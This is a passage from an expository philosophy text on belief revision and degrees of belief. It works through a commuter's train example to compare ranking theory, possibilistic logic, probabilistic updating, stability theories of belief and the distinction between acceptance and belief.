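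Two methods that satisfy all four postulates can lead to different beliefs. Suppose that after watching the empty track, Mara hears from a signal engineer that there was no disruption. In *natural revision*, proposed by Craig Boutilier, she responds to the empty track by moving only the most plausible world without a train to the front, which gives the order C¬N, CN, ¬CN, ¬C¬N. The engineer's report then takes her to CN, so she believes that the train ran after all and that she was mistaken about what she saw. In Abhaya Nayak's *lexicographic revision*, she responds to the empty track by moving all the worlds without a train ahead of the one with a train, which gives C¬N, ¬CN, ¬C¬N, CN. The engineer's report then takes her to ¬CN, so she believes that her timetable is out of date.

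The second postulate also faces an objection. Suppose a clerk tells Mara that the timetable is current and the station café is open, and she then learns that the timetable is not current. This contradicts the clerk's statement as a whole, so by the postulate she should believe what she would have believed if the clerk had said nothing. If she previously had no view about the café, she must stop believing that it is open. She can avoid this by treating the clerk's statement as two pieces of news, but then her beliefs depend on how she divides up what people tell her.

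Hans Rott and others have studied new information that comes with a comparison, such as "accept p at least as firmly as q". Mara might decide that she trusts her eyes at least as much as her timetable. This narrows the choice of method but doesn't settle it, since she could satisfy the comparison by trusting her eyes more or her timetable less.

### Spohn's ranks

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced numbers to solve this problem in 1988. A *rank* is a whole number, or infinity, that measures how firmly a reasoner disbelieves a proposition. A proposition with rank 0 is not disbelieved. Writing κ for rank, the laws are:

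- Something must be true, so κ(A or ¬A) = 0, and κ(contradiction) = ∞.
- κ(A or B) is the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B).
- κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A), as long as κ(A) is finite.

To believe A is to disbelieve ¬A, so the firmness of a belief in A is the rank of ¬A, κ(¬A). If A and ¬A both have rank 0, the reasoner suspends judgment.

Suppose that for Mara ¬N has rank 1 and ¬C has rank 3. She considers the two failures independent, so their ranks add, and ¬C¬N has rank 4. At home she believes N with firmness 1 and C with firmness 3. She then sees that the train did not run and accepts this with firmness n:

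| World | Rank at home | Rank on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| CN: the train runs | 0 | n |
| C¬N: disruption only | 1 | 0 |
| ¬CN: old timetable only | 3 | 2 |
| ¬C¬N: both | 4 | 3 |

The ranks of the worlds without a train all fall by 1, so the most plausible of them has rank 0 and the distances between them stay the same. The rank of the world with a train rises to n. If n is at least 2, the most plausible world in which N is true has rank 2, so Mara believes ¬N with firmness 2. Her firmness in C falls from 3 to 2, because the most plausible world with an old timetable now has rank 2. She still believes that the timetable is current, but the missing train is some evidence against it.

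Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher once proposed, roughly, that a belief is independent of a piece of news if it survives the news. Huber replies that someone can hear that the captain of a soccer team is unfit, have less reason to expect the team to win, and still expect it to win. A theory that records only whether she keeps the belief would miss that she now has less reason for it.

When the engineer rules out a disruption, what Mara should believe also depends on n, which represents how far she trusts her eyes. The remaining worlds are CN, with rank n, and ¬CN, with rank 2. If n is 5, she concludes that the timetable is out of date. If n is 1, she concludes that the train ran and she missed it. If n is 2, she suspends judgment.

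Numerical strengths of belief also allow Mara to undo a change in her beliefs. Hunter (2013) shows in *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* that models which only order possibilities do not always allow this, and he concludes that strengths of belief need to be numerical. Suppose Mara finds a missing train more plausible than a closed café. If she uses lexicographic revision to learn that the train did not run, and then to learn that it did, every world where the train ran becomes more plausible than every world where it did not. She now finds a closed café more plausible than a missing train, although she has learned nothing about cafés. With ranks, she can restore the original distances exactly by returning her belief that the train ran to its original firmness.

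Ranking beliefs also allows the difference between firm beliefs and assumptions to be one of degree. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn point out in *Ranking Theory* that a reasoner can raise the threshold for belief, as people do when someone asks, "Do you really believe that?" At home, Mara believes both C and N if the threshold is 0, but only C if it is 2. Wherever she sets it, the beliefs above it are consistent and include everything that follows logically from them, which is not generally true of beliefs selected by a probability threshold. She could therefore call anything above some level a firm belief and everything else she relies on an assumption, and move the line when more is at stake.

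Someone could defend the two categories by citing propositions with infinite rank, the top of Spohn's scale. Under his rules, no later evidence can make such a proposition believable, so its negation works like a fact in default logic. But a reasoner can reserve infinite rank for contradictions. Then every belief except logical truths can be overturned, and Mara's conditional differs from her assumptions only in how much evidence that would take.

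### The drowning problem

Possibilistic logic, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed from Lotfi Zadeh's work on possibility, is a practical way to reason with graded statements. The user gives each statement a certainty between 0 and 1. If the list is inconsistent, the reasoner finds the highest level for which the statements graded at or above it contradict one another. It then discards every statement at or below that level and applies classical logic to the rest. A program can find the level quickly by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most five consistency checks for sixteen levels.

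Suppose Mara gives her conditional a certainty of 0.9, C 0.7, N 0.3, and S ("the station café is open") 0.2. She then adds ¬R with certainty 1. ¬R, the conditional and C are consistent, but adding N produces a contradiction, so the level of the conflict is 0.3. She keeps C and the conditional and concludes that there was a disruption. But she also loses S, because its certainty is below 0.3, even though it had nothing to do with the conflict.

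This is the *drowning problem*, which also made it impossible in some logics to conclude that penguins have wings. AGM's postulates do not rule it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasoner could satisfy all the postulates and still discard every old belief whenever new information contradicted any of those beliefs.

S drowns because Mara listed it but gave no separate certainty to "R or S". If she held "R or S" more firmly than R, she would keep it on the platform, and together with ¬R it would imply S. But in possibilistic logic, "R or S" has only the certainty that follows from the listed statements. Here that is 0.3, the same as R, so "R or S" drowns too.

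Theorists have proposed several repairs:

- **Continue down the list.** With Brewka's layers, Mara skips N and then adds S. This takes more computation, and statements on the same layer can conflict in many ways. A cheaper version skips the whole layer where the conflict arises, but that still loses S if it shares a layer with N.
- **Remove only what could be to blame.** In Makinson's account of *safe consequence*, a statement is safe if it is not among the least credible members of any minimal set of assumptions that conflicts with the premises. If Mara counts her conditional as an assumption too, the only such set is {C, N, (C ∧ N) → R}. N is the least credible of the three, so everything else is safe, including S. But she may need to find many conflicting sets, and that is slow.
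- **Add penalties.** In possibilistic logic, the implausibility of a world depends only on the most certain statement that is false in it. If N and S are equally certain, a disruption with the café closed is therefore no less plausible than a disruption with the café open. If ranks add, and ¬N and ¬S each have rank 1, those worlds have ranks 2 and 1, so Mara goes on believing that the café is open.
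- **Separate unrelated subjects.** Rohit Parikh proposed dividing a belief set into parts that share no basic vocabulary and changing only the parts that the new information concerns. Mara's belief about the café is then protected unless she believes something that connects the café with the train.

Sometimes Mara should give up the drowned belief. If most disruptions at this station are power cuts, a missing train is also a reason to doubt that the café is open. Adding ranks assumes that the two failures are independent, so in this case she would have to give the combination of a disruption and a closed café a lower rank than the sum.

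### Where the ordering comes from

An ordering can be consistent and still be a bad guide to which beliefs to give up. For Gärdenfors, a belief is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry and deliberation, so a scientist should usually give up a single observation before a law of nature. This might explain why Mara keeps C, since she uses the timetable to plan many journeys and N matters only today. But a belief's usefulness is not evidence that it is true, so if timetables at her station often go out of date, she should doubt hers however much she relies on it.

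The ordering can also be inferred from which beliefs a reasoner gives up. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that, logical truths aside, p ≤ q holds exactly when a reasoner who has to give up "p and q" gives up p. If Mara has to give up "C and N" and she gives up N but keeps C, then N is less entrenched than C. This makes entrenchment observable, but an ordering obtained this way only summarizes her choices and cannot justify them.

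Pearl's *System Z* derives the ordering from the default rules themselves. A rule goes in the lowest layer if some possible situation fits it without violating any other rule. For example, a flying bird with wings that is not a penguin fits "birds fly" and violates nothing. "Penguins do not fly" must go in a higher layer, because a penguin that does not fly is a bird that violates "birds fly". The reasoner prefers the higher rule when the two conflict, so System Z produces the specificity principle without the user supplying it. However, it grades a situation only by the highest rule violated. A penguin that does not fly already violates "birds fly", and lacking wings as well would not lower its grade, so System Z cannot conclude that penguins have wings. It also cannot help Mara, because C and N are equally general.

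Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors try to explain expectations by the structure of concepts. They use *conceptual spaces*, geometric models in which similar things are close together. A robin is close to the center of the region for birds and a penguin is near its edge, which could explain why people expect an unfamiliar bird to fly. It is less clear how to use similarity to rank a timetable against the absence of disruptions.

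The ordering might represent how confident a reasoner is in each belief or how confident it ought to be. Makinson observes that a logician need not choose between these readings, because the proofs work under any interpretation. Philosophers want to know which is meant, since only the second would make the resulting conclusions reasonable.

Numbers are harder to explain than an ordering, because Mara has to know what it means for C to be three times as firm as N. Spohn argues that ranks can be measured by asking a reasoner to give up beliefs in succession. Suppose Mara believes with firmness 2 that the library opens at ten (L), which she considers unrelated to the trains. If she is asked to give up "C and L", she drops L, because C has firmness 3. If she is first asked to give up R, which has firmness 1, her firmness in C falls to 2. When she is then asked to give up "C and L", she drops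 both, because they are now equally firm. An observer who knew none of the numbers could infer from her responses that the firmness of C equals that of R plus that of L.

Matthias Hild and Spohn proved that if a reasoner's successive contractions follow the laws of ranking theory, two in a row are enough to determine all of the reasoner's ranks up to multiplication by a constant. Ranks of 1 and 3 for Mara's ¬N and ¬C are therefore equivalent to ranks of 2 and 6, but the ratio between them is meaningful. Kern-Isberner and colleagues point out that this makes ranks hard to compare between people, much as it is hard to compare how much two people enjoy something. If Mara and her neighbor both assign a rank of 3, that doesn't show which of them is more confident. They add that psychologists have used bets to measure probabilities in experiments but have not used contractions to measure ranks.

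Huber interprets the numbers as counts of witnesses. The rank of a proposition is the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it before the reasoner stopped disbelieving it. Mara would stop believing N if one such source said there was a disruption, but she would stop believing C only if three sources said it was false. Real sources are seldom independent or equally reliable, and Huber uses these minimal sources as a theoretical unit for expressing the reliability of real ones. He proves, under some further assumptions, that firmness measured in this way must follow Spohn's laws if a reasoner's beliefs are to remain consistent and logically closed through any finite series of experiences. Mara therefore has a reason to use ranks if she wants such beliefs, but the proof does not determine whether ¬C should have rank 3 or rank 1. To decide that, she would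 have to find out how often the timetable changes.

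## Replacing firm beliefs with probabilities

Suppose Mara estimates from the station's records that a timetable like hers is current 99 times in 100, and that nine days in ten pass without a disruption. She could use these figures to rank C ("the timetable is current") above N ("there is no disruption"), but some philosophers think she should instead use them as her *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Her credence would be 0.99 in C and 0.9 in N. On this view, she never assumes C or N outright, so she never has to retract them. New evidence only raises or lowers her credences. Genin's *Full & Partial Belief* quotes Richard Jeffrey's suspicion that Frank Ramsey, a pioneer of this approach, had already "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief.

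Credences should obey the laws of probability. None is below 0, a logical truth has credence 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* supports this with an argument about betting. A person's credence in A is roughly the highest price they would pay for a bet that returns $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 60 cents for a bet on each, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one of the bets would return $1, so they would lose 20 cents whether or not it rained.

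Losing money is a practical failing, though, and not obviously a mistake about the weather, so James Joyce argued from accuracy instead. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsity as 0. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain then have a total inaccuracy of 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 in each have a total inaccuracy of 0.50, so they are closer to the truth in either case.

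### Conditionalization

A reasoner who learns E and nothing more should replace each credence P(A) with the conditional credence

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

This is *conditionalization*. In practice, Mara sets the credence of every world that E rules out to 0 and scales up the others until they add up to 1. Suppose again that the train runs only if C and N both hold, and that the two can fail independently. Her credence in R ("the 9:00 runs") is then 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. When she sees that the train did not run, she divides the credences of the other three worlds by 0.109:

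| World | Credence at home | Credence on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| CN: the train runs | 0.891 | 0 |
| C¬N: disruption only | 0.099 | 0.908 |
| ¬CN: old timetable only | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| ¬C¬N: both | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Her credence in C falls from 0.99 to about 0.908, and her credence in N falls from 0.9 to about 0.083. She does not have to choose which of the two to give up. She also does not have to rule out that both failed, whereas Makinson's default assumptions did rule this out. Suppose she thought that engineering works sometimes upset both at once, and so at home had a credence of 0.005 that both would fail, while keeping 0.99 and 0.9 for C and N. Her credence on the platform that both had failed would then be about 0.048.

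Conditionalization also handles the neighbor's remark that Mara's timetable may be out of date. The remark is consistent with C, which made it hard to handle in default logic and AGM, but it can still lower her credence in C. Suppose the neighbor would say this half the time if the timetable were out of date and a tenth of the time if it were current. Hearing it lowers Mara's credence in C to about 0.952 and in R to about 0.857, while her credence in N stays at 0.9.

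However, some assumptions remain. Mara's table has no world in which C and N hold and the train still doesn't run, so nothing she sees could make her doubt her conditional. She could add such worlds, but she would need a credence for each. She also assumed that the two failures were independent, which let her calculate four credences from two.

### Uncertain evidence

Conditionalization treats the evidence as certain. On a foggy morning Mara might become only 95 percent confident that no train came. Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which uses her new credence in E, written P′(E):

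P′(A) = P(A | E) × P′(E) + P(A | ¬E) × P′(¬E)

She first works out what her credence in A would be if she were certain of E, and if she were certain of ¬E, then takes a weighted average of the two. Here C becomes 0.95 × 0.908 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.913, and N becomes about 0.128. *A Unified Characterization of Belief Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2014) treats conditionalization as the response to learning that something happened, and Jeffrey's rule as the response to learning new probabilities.

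The remaining 5 percent matters if a signal engineer then tells Mara that there was no disruption, and she trusts the engineer completely. Two worlds remain, one in which the timetable is out of date (credence about 0.61) and one in which the train ran and she missed it in the fog (about 0.39). If she had been certain that no train came, she would have had to conclude that the timetable was out of date. As with Spohn's ranks, the second revision depends on how far she trusted her eyes the first time. She can also undo a change exactly by returning R to its original credence of 0.891. Jeffrey's rule does not determine how confident she should be after looking into the fog, so she has to supply the 0.95 herself.

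### Belief as high probability

Mara would normally say that she believes the timetable is current, not that she has a credence of 0.99 in C. If she has credences, what is this belief?

Equating belief with a credence of 1 seems too strong. As Genin reports, Jonathan Roorda pointed out that someone can believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States and still refuse a bet that pays a dollar if he was and loses a million if he was not. Conditionalization could also never lower a credence of 1.

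The usual alternative is the *Lockean thesis*, named after John Locke, which is that a person should believe any statement whose credence is at or above some threshold below 1. With a threshold of 0.9, Mara believes C (0.99) and N (0.9). But she does not believe "C and N", because its credence is 0.891, so she does not believe that the train will run. A slightly lower threshold would avoid this, but the problem returns when there are more assumptions. Eleven independent statements with a credence of 0.99 each have a joint credence of about 0.895.

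Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox*, which also troubled the argumentation theorists, is a worse problem because the beliefs contradict one another. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.9 chance of losing, so Mara believes that every ticket will lose and also that one will win. Raising the threshold for belief to 0.999 does not help, because a lottery with a thousand tickets produces the same contradiction.

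David Makinson described the *preface paradox* in 1965. A careful author believes every statement in her book, but she also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere, as authors often admit in their prefaces. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet her modesty seems reasonable. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each, her credence that all of them are true is only about 0.05.

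Kyburg concluded that people need not believe the conjunction of everything they believe. This lets the author keep both the claims and the preface, and it would be foolish to drop either. But it is a problem for Mara, who believes C and N and knows that together they guarantee that the train will run. On Kyburg's view, she is not entitled to combine these beliefs and draw that conclusion.

Pollock proposed keeping the threshold but adding an exception, so that a high credence is a reason for belief unless the statement belongs to an inconsistent set of statements that all have high credences. This blocks the lottery beliefs, but Kevin Korb showed with an example that it blocks nearly every other belief too. In the ten-ticket lottery, the statements "the timetable is out of date or ticket 1 loses", "the timetable is out of date or ticket 2 loses", and so on each have a credence of at least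 0.9. Together with C, they imply that every ticket loses, which is impossible. C therefore belongs to an inconsistent set of highly probable statements, so under Pollock's rule Mara is not allowed to believe it. The same argument works against any statement that is not certain.

Lara Buchak doubts that any threshold could work, because the kind of evidence matters too. Suppose a bus hits a parked car. In one version, the blue company runs 90 percent of the buses in the area. In another, the blue and red companies run equally many buses, and a witness who is right 90 percent of the time says that the bus was blue. The credence that a blue bus hit the car is 0.9 in both versions, but Buchak thinks it is rational to believe this outright only on the word of the witness. If she is right, Mara cannot rationally believe N just because nine days in ten pass without a disruption.

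### Leitgeb's stable sets

According to Staffel, Hannes Leitgeb wants to reconcile three assumptions: that rational beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction, that credences obey the laws of probability, and that the Lockean thesis is true. He does so by letting the Lockean threshold for belief depend on the person's credences and circumstances.

A proposition is *stable* if its probability would stay above one half after the reasoner learned anything consistent with it. To test this, we can look for the worst possible news. That is news which leaves only the least probable world where the proposition is true, together with all the worlds where it is false. The proposition is therefore stable if its least probable world is more probable than everything outside it. Apart from the set of all four worlds, Mara has three stable sets at home:

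| Stable set | Credence | Its least probable world | Everything outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and N | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| C | 0.990 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| C or N | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

N alone is not stable, since learning that the train is not running would lower its probability to 0.083. The three sets are nested and match the innermost three spheres that Grove's method used for Mara. Her probabilities now determine the ordering, which she had to supply herself in the earlier account. To revise by ¬R, she takes the smallest stable set consistent with ¬R, which is C, keeps the part of it where the train does not run, and concludes that there was a disruption. Leitgeb proved that anyone who follows AGM, and who believes only propositions with a probability above one half before and after every revision, must revise in this way.

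The strongest thing Mara believes must be one of the stable sets. If it is "C and N", her threshold is 0.891, and she believes C, N and R. If she is more cautious and chooses C, her threshold is 0.99, and she believes C but not N or R. In both cases her beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them. A threshold of 0.9 did not work because it lies between these two thresholds.

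Leitgeb's theory avoids the lottery paradox by not allowing anyone to believe that a particular ticket will lose. Someone who believed this of ticket 1 might learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, and their credence would drop to one half. This verdict seems sensible for lotteries, but less so in a case that Kelly and Lin describe. A doctor gives her patient Job a probability of 1/2 of living exactly one month, 1/4 of living exactly two, 1/8 of living exactly three, and so on. Her credence that he will die within the year is above 0.999. But each number of months is as probable as all the larger numbers together, so none of her estimates is stable, and the theory does not allow her to believe anything about how long Job will live. If she were slightly more confident that he will die in the first month, and slightly less confident about the third, she could believe that he has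 at most two months. In *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* (2017), Hans Rott develops the charge that Leitgeb's theory is excessively skeptical.

### Lin and Kelly's odds

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, think the trouble comes from AGM's Vacuity postulate, under which a reasoner keeps every old belief when new information is consistent with them. In their example, at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot shows us car keys and a license, and Havit does nothing. Suppose our credences are 0.6 that Nogot owns one, 0.3 that Havit does and 0.1 that neither does, and we believe that somebody owns a Ford. Then we learn that Nogot was pretending. This is consistent with our belief that somebody owns a Ford, so Vacuity requires us to keep that belief and conclude that Havit owns one. But we held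 the belief mainly because of Nogot, and we have learned nothing in Havit's favor.

Lin and Kelly compare the odds between possible answers to a question. A reasoner rejects an answer if the most probable answer is more than t times as probable, and believes that one of the remaining answers is true. With t = 5, the reasoner first rejects "nobody", since Nogot is six times as probable. Once Nogot is ruled out, Havit is only three times as probable as "nobody", so the reasoner has no opinion about which of the two is true.

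Suppose Mara uses this rule with t = 20. At home, CN is 9 times as probable as C¬N, 99 times as probable as ¬CN and 891 times as probable as ¬C¬N. She rejects the last two and believes C. On the platform, C¬N is the most probable world, but it is only 11 times as probable as ¬CN. She can no longer reject ¬CN, so she stops believing C and believes only that exactly one thing went wrong. Under AGM, she would have to keep believing C, since C is consistent with a missing train.

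No ordering of the kind that Gärdenfors or Grove used could produce this result. In those orderings, if a first and second world are equally plausible, and the second and a third are equally plausible, then the first and third are equally plausible too. Under the odds rule, Mara cannot separate CN from C¬N, or C¬N from ¬CN, but she can separate CN from ¬CN.

The rule has a practical advantage, which Lin and Kelly call *tracking*. Conditionalization does not change the odds between worlds that the evidence does not rule out, so Mara can record which worlds are more than 20 times as probable as which others and revise her beliefs from that list alone. She will reach the same beliefs as if she had updated all her credences and applied the rule again. Lin and Kelly proved that when a question has three or more answers, no rule can both track conditionalization and obey AGM unless it is unreasonable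 in some other way, such as almost never settling on an answer or almost always settling on one.

A low enough Lockean threshold avoids the clash with Vacuity. Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson proved that thresholds up to (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, satisfy AGM's six basic postulates as long as the beliefs before and after revision are consistent and closed under logical consequence. But at that threshold, Mara would believe things she thought had more than a one-in-three chance of being false.

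### Goodman and Salow's rule

Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, object that Lin and Kelly's rule can recommend believing something very improbable. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a deck of cards is normal and a 10 percent chance that it is a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. Someone about to draw a card asks whether the deck is normal and, if so, which card they will draw. The probability that the deck is normal and they draw a given card is about 0.017, while the probability of a trick deck is 0.1, nearly six times as much. With t = 5, the rule therefore recommends believing that it is a trick deck.

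Goodman and Salow's own rule prevents this by using total probabilities. The reasoner lists answers from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. Equally probable answers enter the list together. The reasoner then believes that one of the listed answers is true, and so never believes anything less probable than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, Mara's list at home contains CN (0.891) and then C¬N, which brings the total to 0.99, so she believes C. On the platform, C¬N has a probability of only 0.908, so she has to add ¬CN. She therefore gives up C, as she did under Lin and Kelly's rule.

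They defend this kind of retraction with the example of a coin that someone flips until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, an observer believes at first that heads will come up within seven flips, which has a probability of about 0.992. The first flip lands tails. The observer should now expect heads within the next seven flips, which means by the eighth flip and no longer by the seventh. Vacuity would not allow this change, because one tail is consistent with heads by the seventh flip. After six tails, an observer who had obeyed Vacuity would be convinced that the next flip will be heads, although the chance is one half. This seems a decisive objection to Vacuity for beliefs that rest on probabilities.

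Under Goodman and Salow's rule, as under AGM, a reasoner who learns something they already believed never has to give up a belief. But they may gain one, which AGM and Lin and Kelly's rule both forbid. For example, if the observer already believes that heads came up within the first seven flips and someone confirms it, the observer can then believe that it came up within the first six.

A reasoner can even reverse a belief after learning something consistent with it. Suppose the only question is whether the deck is normal, and the threshold for belief is 0.85. Before drawing a card, the person believes the deck is normal. They then draw an ace of spades, which is possible with a normal deck. But the draw raises the probability of a trick deck to about 0.85, just enough for them to believe they have a trick deck instead.

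Goodman and Salow treat the evidence as certain. Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues (2025) developed a form of revision in which the reasoner believes the new information even though its probability may stay below 1, as Mara might want to do in the fog.

### How finely to divide the possibilities

In all three theories, what Mara believes can depend on how she divides up the possibilities, and Leitgeb's is especially sensitive to this. Suppose she also wonders about the last digit of the serial number on a banknote in her pocket. Each of her four worlds becomes ten equally probable ones. The ten versions of CN now have a credence of 0.0891 each, which is less than the total of 0.109 outside "C and N", so "C and N" is no longer stable. C and "C or N" are no longer stable either, for the same reason (0.0099 against 0.010 for C, and 0.0009 against 0.001 for "C or N"). On Leitgeb's theory, Mara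 therefore may not believe anything about the train, the timetable or the signals while she is also considering the banknote's last digit.

This happens because a stable belief has to survive any news consistent with it, however strange. If Mara learned that either the train did not run, or it ran and the digit is 7, her credence in R would fall to about 0.45. A defender of Leitgeb can reply that nobody learns such a thing, and that Mara has no reason to combine the two questions. But people do think about unrelated matters at the same time, and it is odd that they should lose their beliefs by doing so.

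Lin and Kelly's rule and Goodman and Salow's both pass this test. The banknote changes neither the odds between corresponding worlds nor the totals, so Mara goes on believing C. But both rules have trouble elsewhere, because what they allow someone to believe depends on the question. Before a hundred flips of a fair coin, it is reasonable to believe that there will not be more than 90 heads. Both rules allow this belief if the question is how many heads there will be. If the question is what the exact sequence will be, every answer is equally probable, and neither rule allows any belief about the result. Goodman and Salow accept that belief is relative to a question, usually the one that people are discussing. That fits how people talk, but it means that two people with the same evidence and the same credences can believe different things because they are asking different questions.

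### Is outright belief worth keeping?

Given these difficulties, a probabilist may ask why anyone needs outright belief. Suppose Mara has a job interview at the coast, missing it would cost her $1,000, and she can reserve a taxi for $20 in case the train does not run. If her credence that the train won't run is 0.109, her expected loss without the taxi is $109, so she should reserve one. If she reasoned only from the belief that the train will run, the taxi would be a waste of $20. If credences and preferences already determine what a person should do, defenders of outright belief have to explain what it adds. Mark Kaplan calls this the *Bayesian Challenge*.

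One answer is that people cannot do the calculations. Thirty yes-or-no statements have more than a billion combinations, and a reasoner without shortcuts would need a credence for each. A probabilist can reply that thirty credences are enough if the statements are independent. But Mara would then be relying on independence without having checked it, much as she used to rely on N. Gilbert Harman objects that people have few explicit credences, so a theory of credences may describe how they are disposed to act without guiding how they should reason.

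Planning is another reason to keep firm beliefs. Once Mara believes that the 9:00 will run, she can arrange to meet a friend at the coast, choose a restaurant and promise to be there by noon. With only a credence of 0.891, she would have to account at every later step for the chance that it won't run. Her friend also needs to know whether she is coming, and may not find a probability much use. The probabilist can accept all this and still regard belief as rounding, a shortcut that is sensible when little is at stake. On that view, Mara needs her credences to know when to stop rounding, as she did with the taxi.

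Genin suggests a division of labor that would explain why beliefs should track credences in the way Lin and Kelly propose. During the day, a person reasons quickly with outright beliefs. Overnight, they do the slower work of updating their credences, in case a difficult decision comes up. If the beliefs track the credences, the person wakes up with the same beliefs they went to sleep with. Genin also thinks the Bayesian Challenge may be persuasive partly because theorists worked out how to make decisions with credences before they tried to do it with beliefs. Lin has since developed a decision theory that uses outright beliefs.

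Harman, unlike the probabilist, thinks that people mostly have outright beliefs, and that the strength of a belief is only how hard it would be to give up. Staffel offers a counterexample. Someone draws marbles from a huge jar without knowing what proportion are black. After 19 black marbles in 20 draws, their credence that the last marble they will draw is black is 0.95. After 900,000 black marbles in a million draws, it would be 0.90. The lower credence is much harder to shift. If the next ten marbles are all red, and the person matches their credence to the proportion of black marbles drawn so far, the credence of 0.95 drops to about 0.63, while the credence of 0.90 hardly changes.

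Harman could answer that the person has no credence about the last marble, only an outright belief about how probable black is. The example is also a problem for anyone who wants to measure firmness by a single credence. Mara's 0.9 for N could come from ten years of station records or from her first ten mornings as a commuter. To know how easily she would give it up, we would also need her credences in N given the things she might learn.

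## Assuming something without believing it

Two commuters can both have a credence of 0.9 in N ("there is no disruption") while only one of them plans her day as if N were true. Some philosophers conclude that relying on a proposition is a different attitude from believing it, rather than a weaker degree of belief. They call this reliance *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for a purpose, whether or not one believes it.

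In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter reports that the philosopher Jonathan Cohen defined acceptance as a policy of using a proposition as a premise in some or all contexts. Cohen thought that acceptance is voluntary, unlike belief. If someone offered Mara $100 to believe N, she could not do so just by deciding to, but she could easily decide to plan on it. Belief also comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, whereas Mara either includes N among her premises or leaves it out. People who accept some premises must also accept whatever they see follows from them, although they need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

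This last contrast would help Mara combine her assumptions. With a threshold of 0.9, the Lockean thesis let her believe C ("the timetable is current") and N separately but not together. If she accepts both, she can conclude R ("the 9:00 runs"). In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén uses Cohen's distinction to argue that what people take as given when they try to understand something must be consistent and closed under deduction, but their beliefs need not be. The author in the preface paradox can then doubt her book as a whole and still be accountable for what its claims imply.

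Suppose a critic proves that the claims in a writer's book imply a conclusion the writer rejects. The writer can't reply that she stands by the claims but still rejects the conclusion. A probabilist can explain why when the claims are few. If she has a credence of 0.9 in each of three independent claims, her credence that the conclusion is false can be at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so she should not believe that it is false. With 22 such claims, the limit rises above 0.9, so she could have high credence in each claim and also that the conclusion is false, but the critic's objection seems no weaker.

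### Planning on what one doubts

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that what people reasonably take for granted can vary with the situation in a way that belief does not. In one of his examples, a man has to decide whether he can afford to do a construction project all at once or should split it in two. Each contractor can give him only a range of possible costs. To be safe, he assumes that every cost will be at the top of its range and checks whether he has enough money. If he were instead offered a bet on the total cost, with the closest guess winning, he would not make that assumption.

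Suppose four contractors each give a man an estimate of between $10,000 and $15,000. He budgets for $60,000, but he might bet on $50,000. He is equally confident about the costs in both cases and changes only what he takes for granted. If the bill comes to $48,000, his budget rested on a false premise, but he made no mistake in using it. Someone who believed that the bill would be $60,000 would have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Pascal Engel the view that this difference separates belief from acceptance, since only belief is correct exactly when its content is true.

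Bratman gives other reasons for accepting what one doubts. A man whose close friend is accused of a terrible crime may, out of loyalty, assume the friend is innocent when planning a dinner party, but he should not assume this if he is on a jury. A soldier who has just written a letter doubting that he will survive the day still plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there to make it, because he could not plan the day otherwise.

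### Supposition and pretense

Bratman distinguishes acceptance from supposition and pretense. If Mara supposes that there is a strike, to work out how she would reach the coast, she cancels nothing and can drop the supposition once she has her answer. If she accepts that there is a strike, she books a seat on the bus. Pretense affects what she does in front of others but not her own planning. She might assure a nervous friend that the train will run and then quietly look up the buses.

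Soter thinks that earlier accounts left the line between acceptance and supposition unclear because they did not explain what happens in the mind of someone who accepts something. In Soter's account, the person keeps a belief from having its usual effects and redirects their thoughts and actions. Someone who expects a friend to be late for lunch can accept that the friend will be on time by arriving early, making no other plans and not dwelling on the friend's recent lateness. This takes effort, so the person may slip back into relying on the belief when distracted. Soter's evidence comes from psychological research on how people control their responses to emotions, and it applies to beliefs only by analogy. The account fits the soldier better than it fits Mara, who normally ignores disruptions without effort and would find it harder to keep them all in mind.

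Other philosophers use "acceptance" differently. For Bas van Fraassen, accepting a scientific theory means believing it is right about everything observable and committing to use its concepts to deal with any future phenomena. A physicist could therefore accept a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. Robert Stalnaker uses "acceptance" for any way of treating a proposition as true, so belief, presupposition and supposition are all kinds of acceptance. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, objects that people do not always accept what they believe. The man with the construction project believes the bill will be about $50,000 but refuses to plan on it.

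### What begins and ends an acceptance

In default logic, Mara's facts rule out any assumption that contradicts them. People can, however, accept something that contradicts their beliefs. Soter describes a lawyer who believes her client is guilty but accepts in court that the client is innocent. She does not have to retract either the belief or the premise, because she keeps the belief out of her reasoning about the defense.

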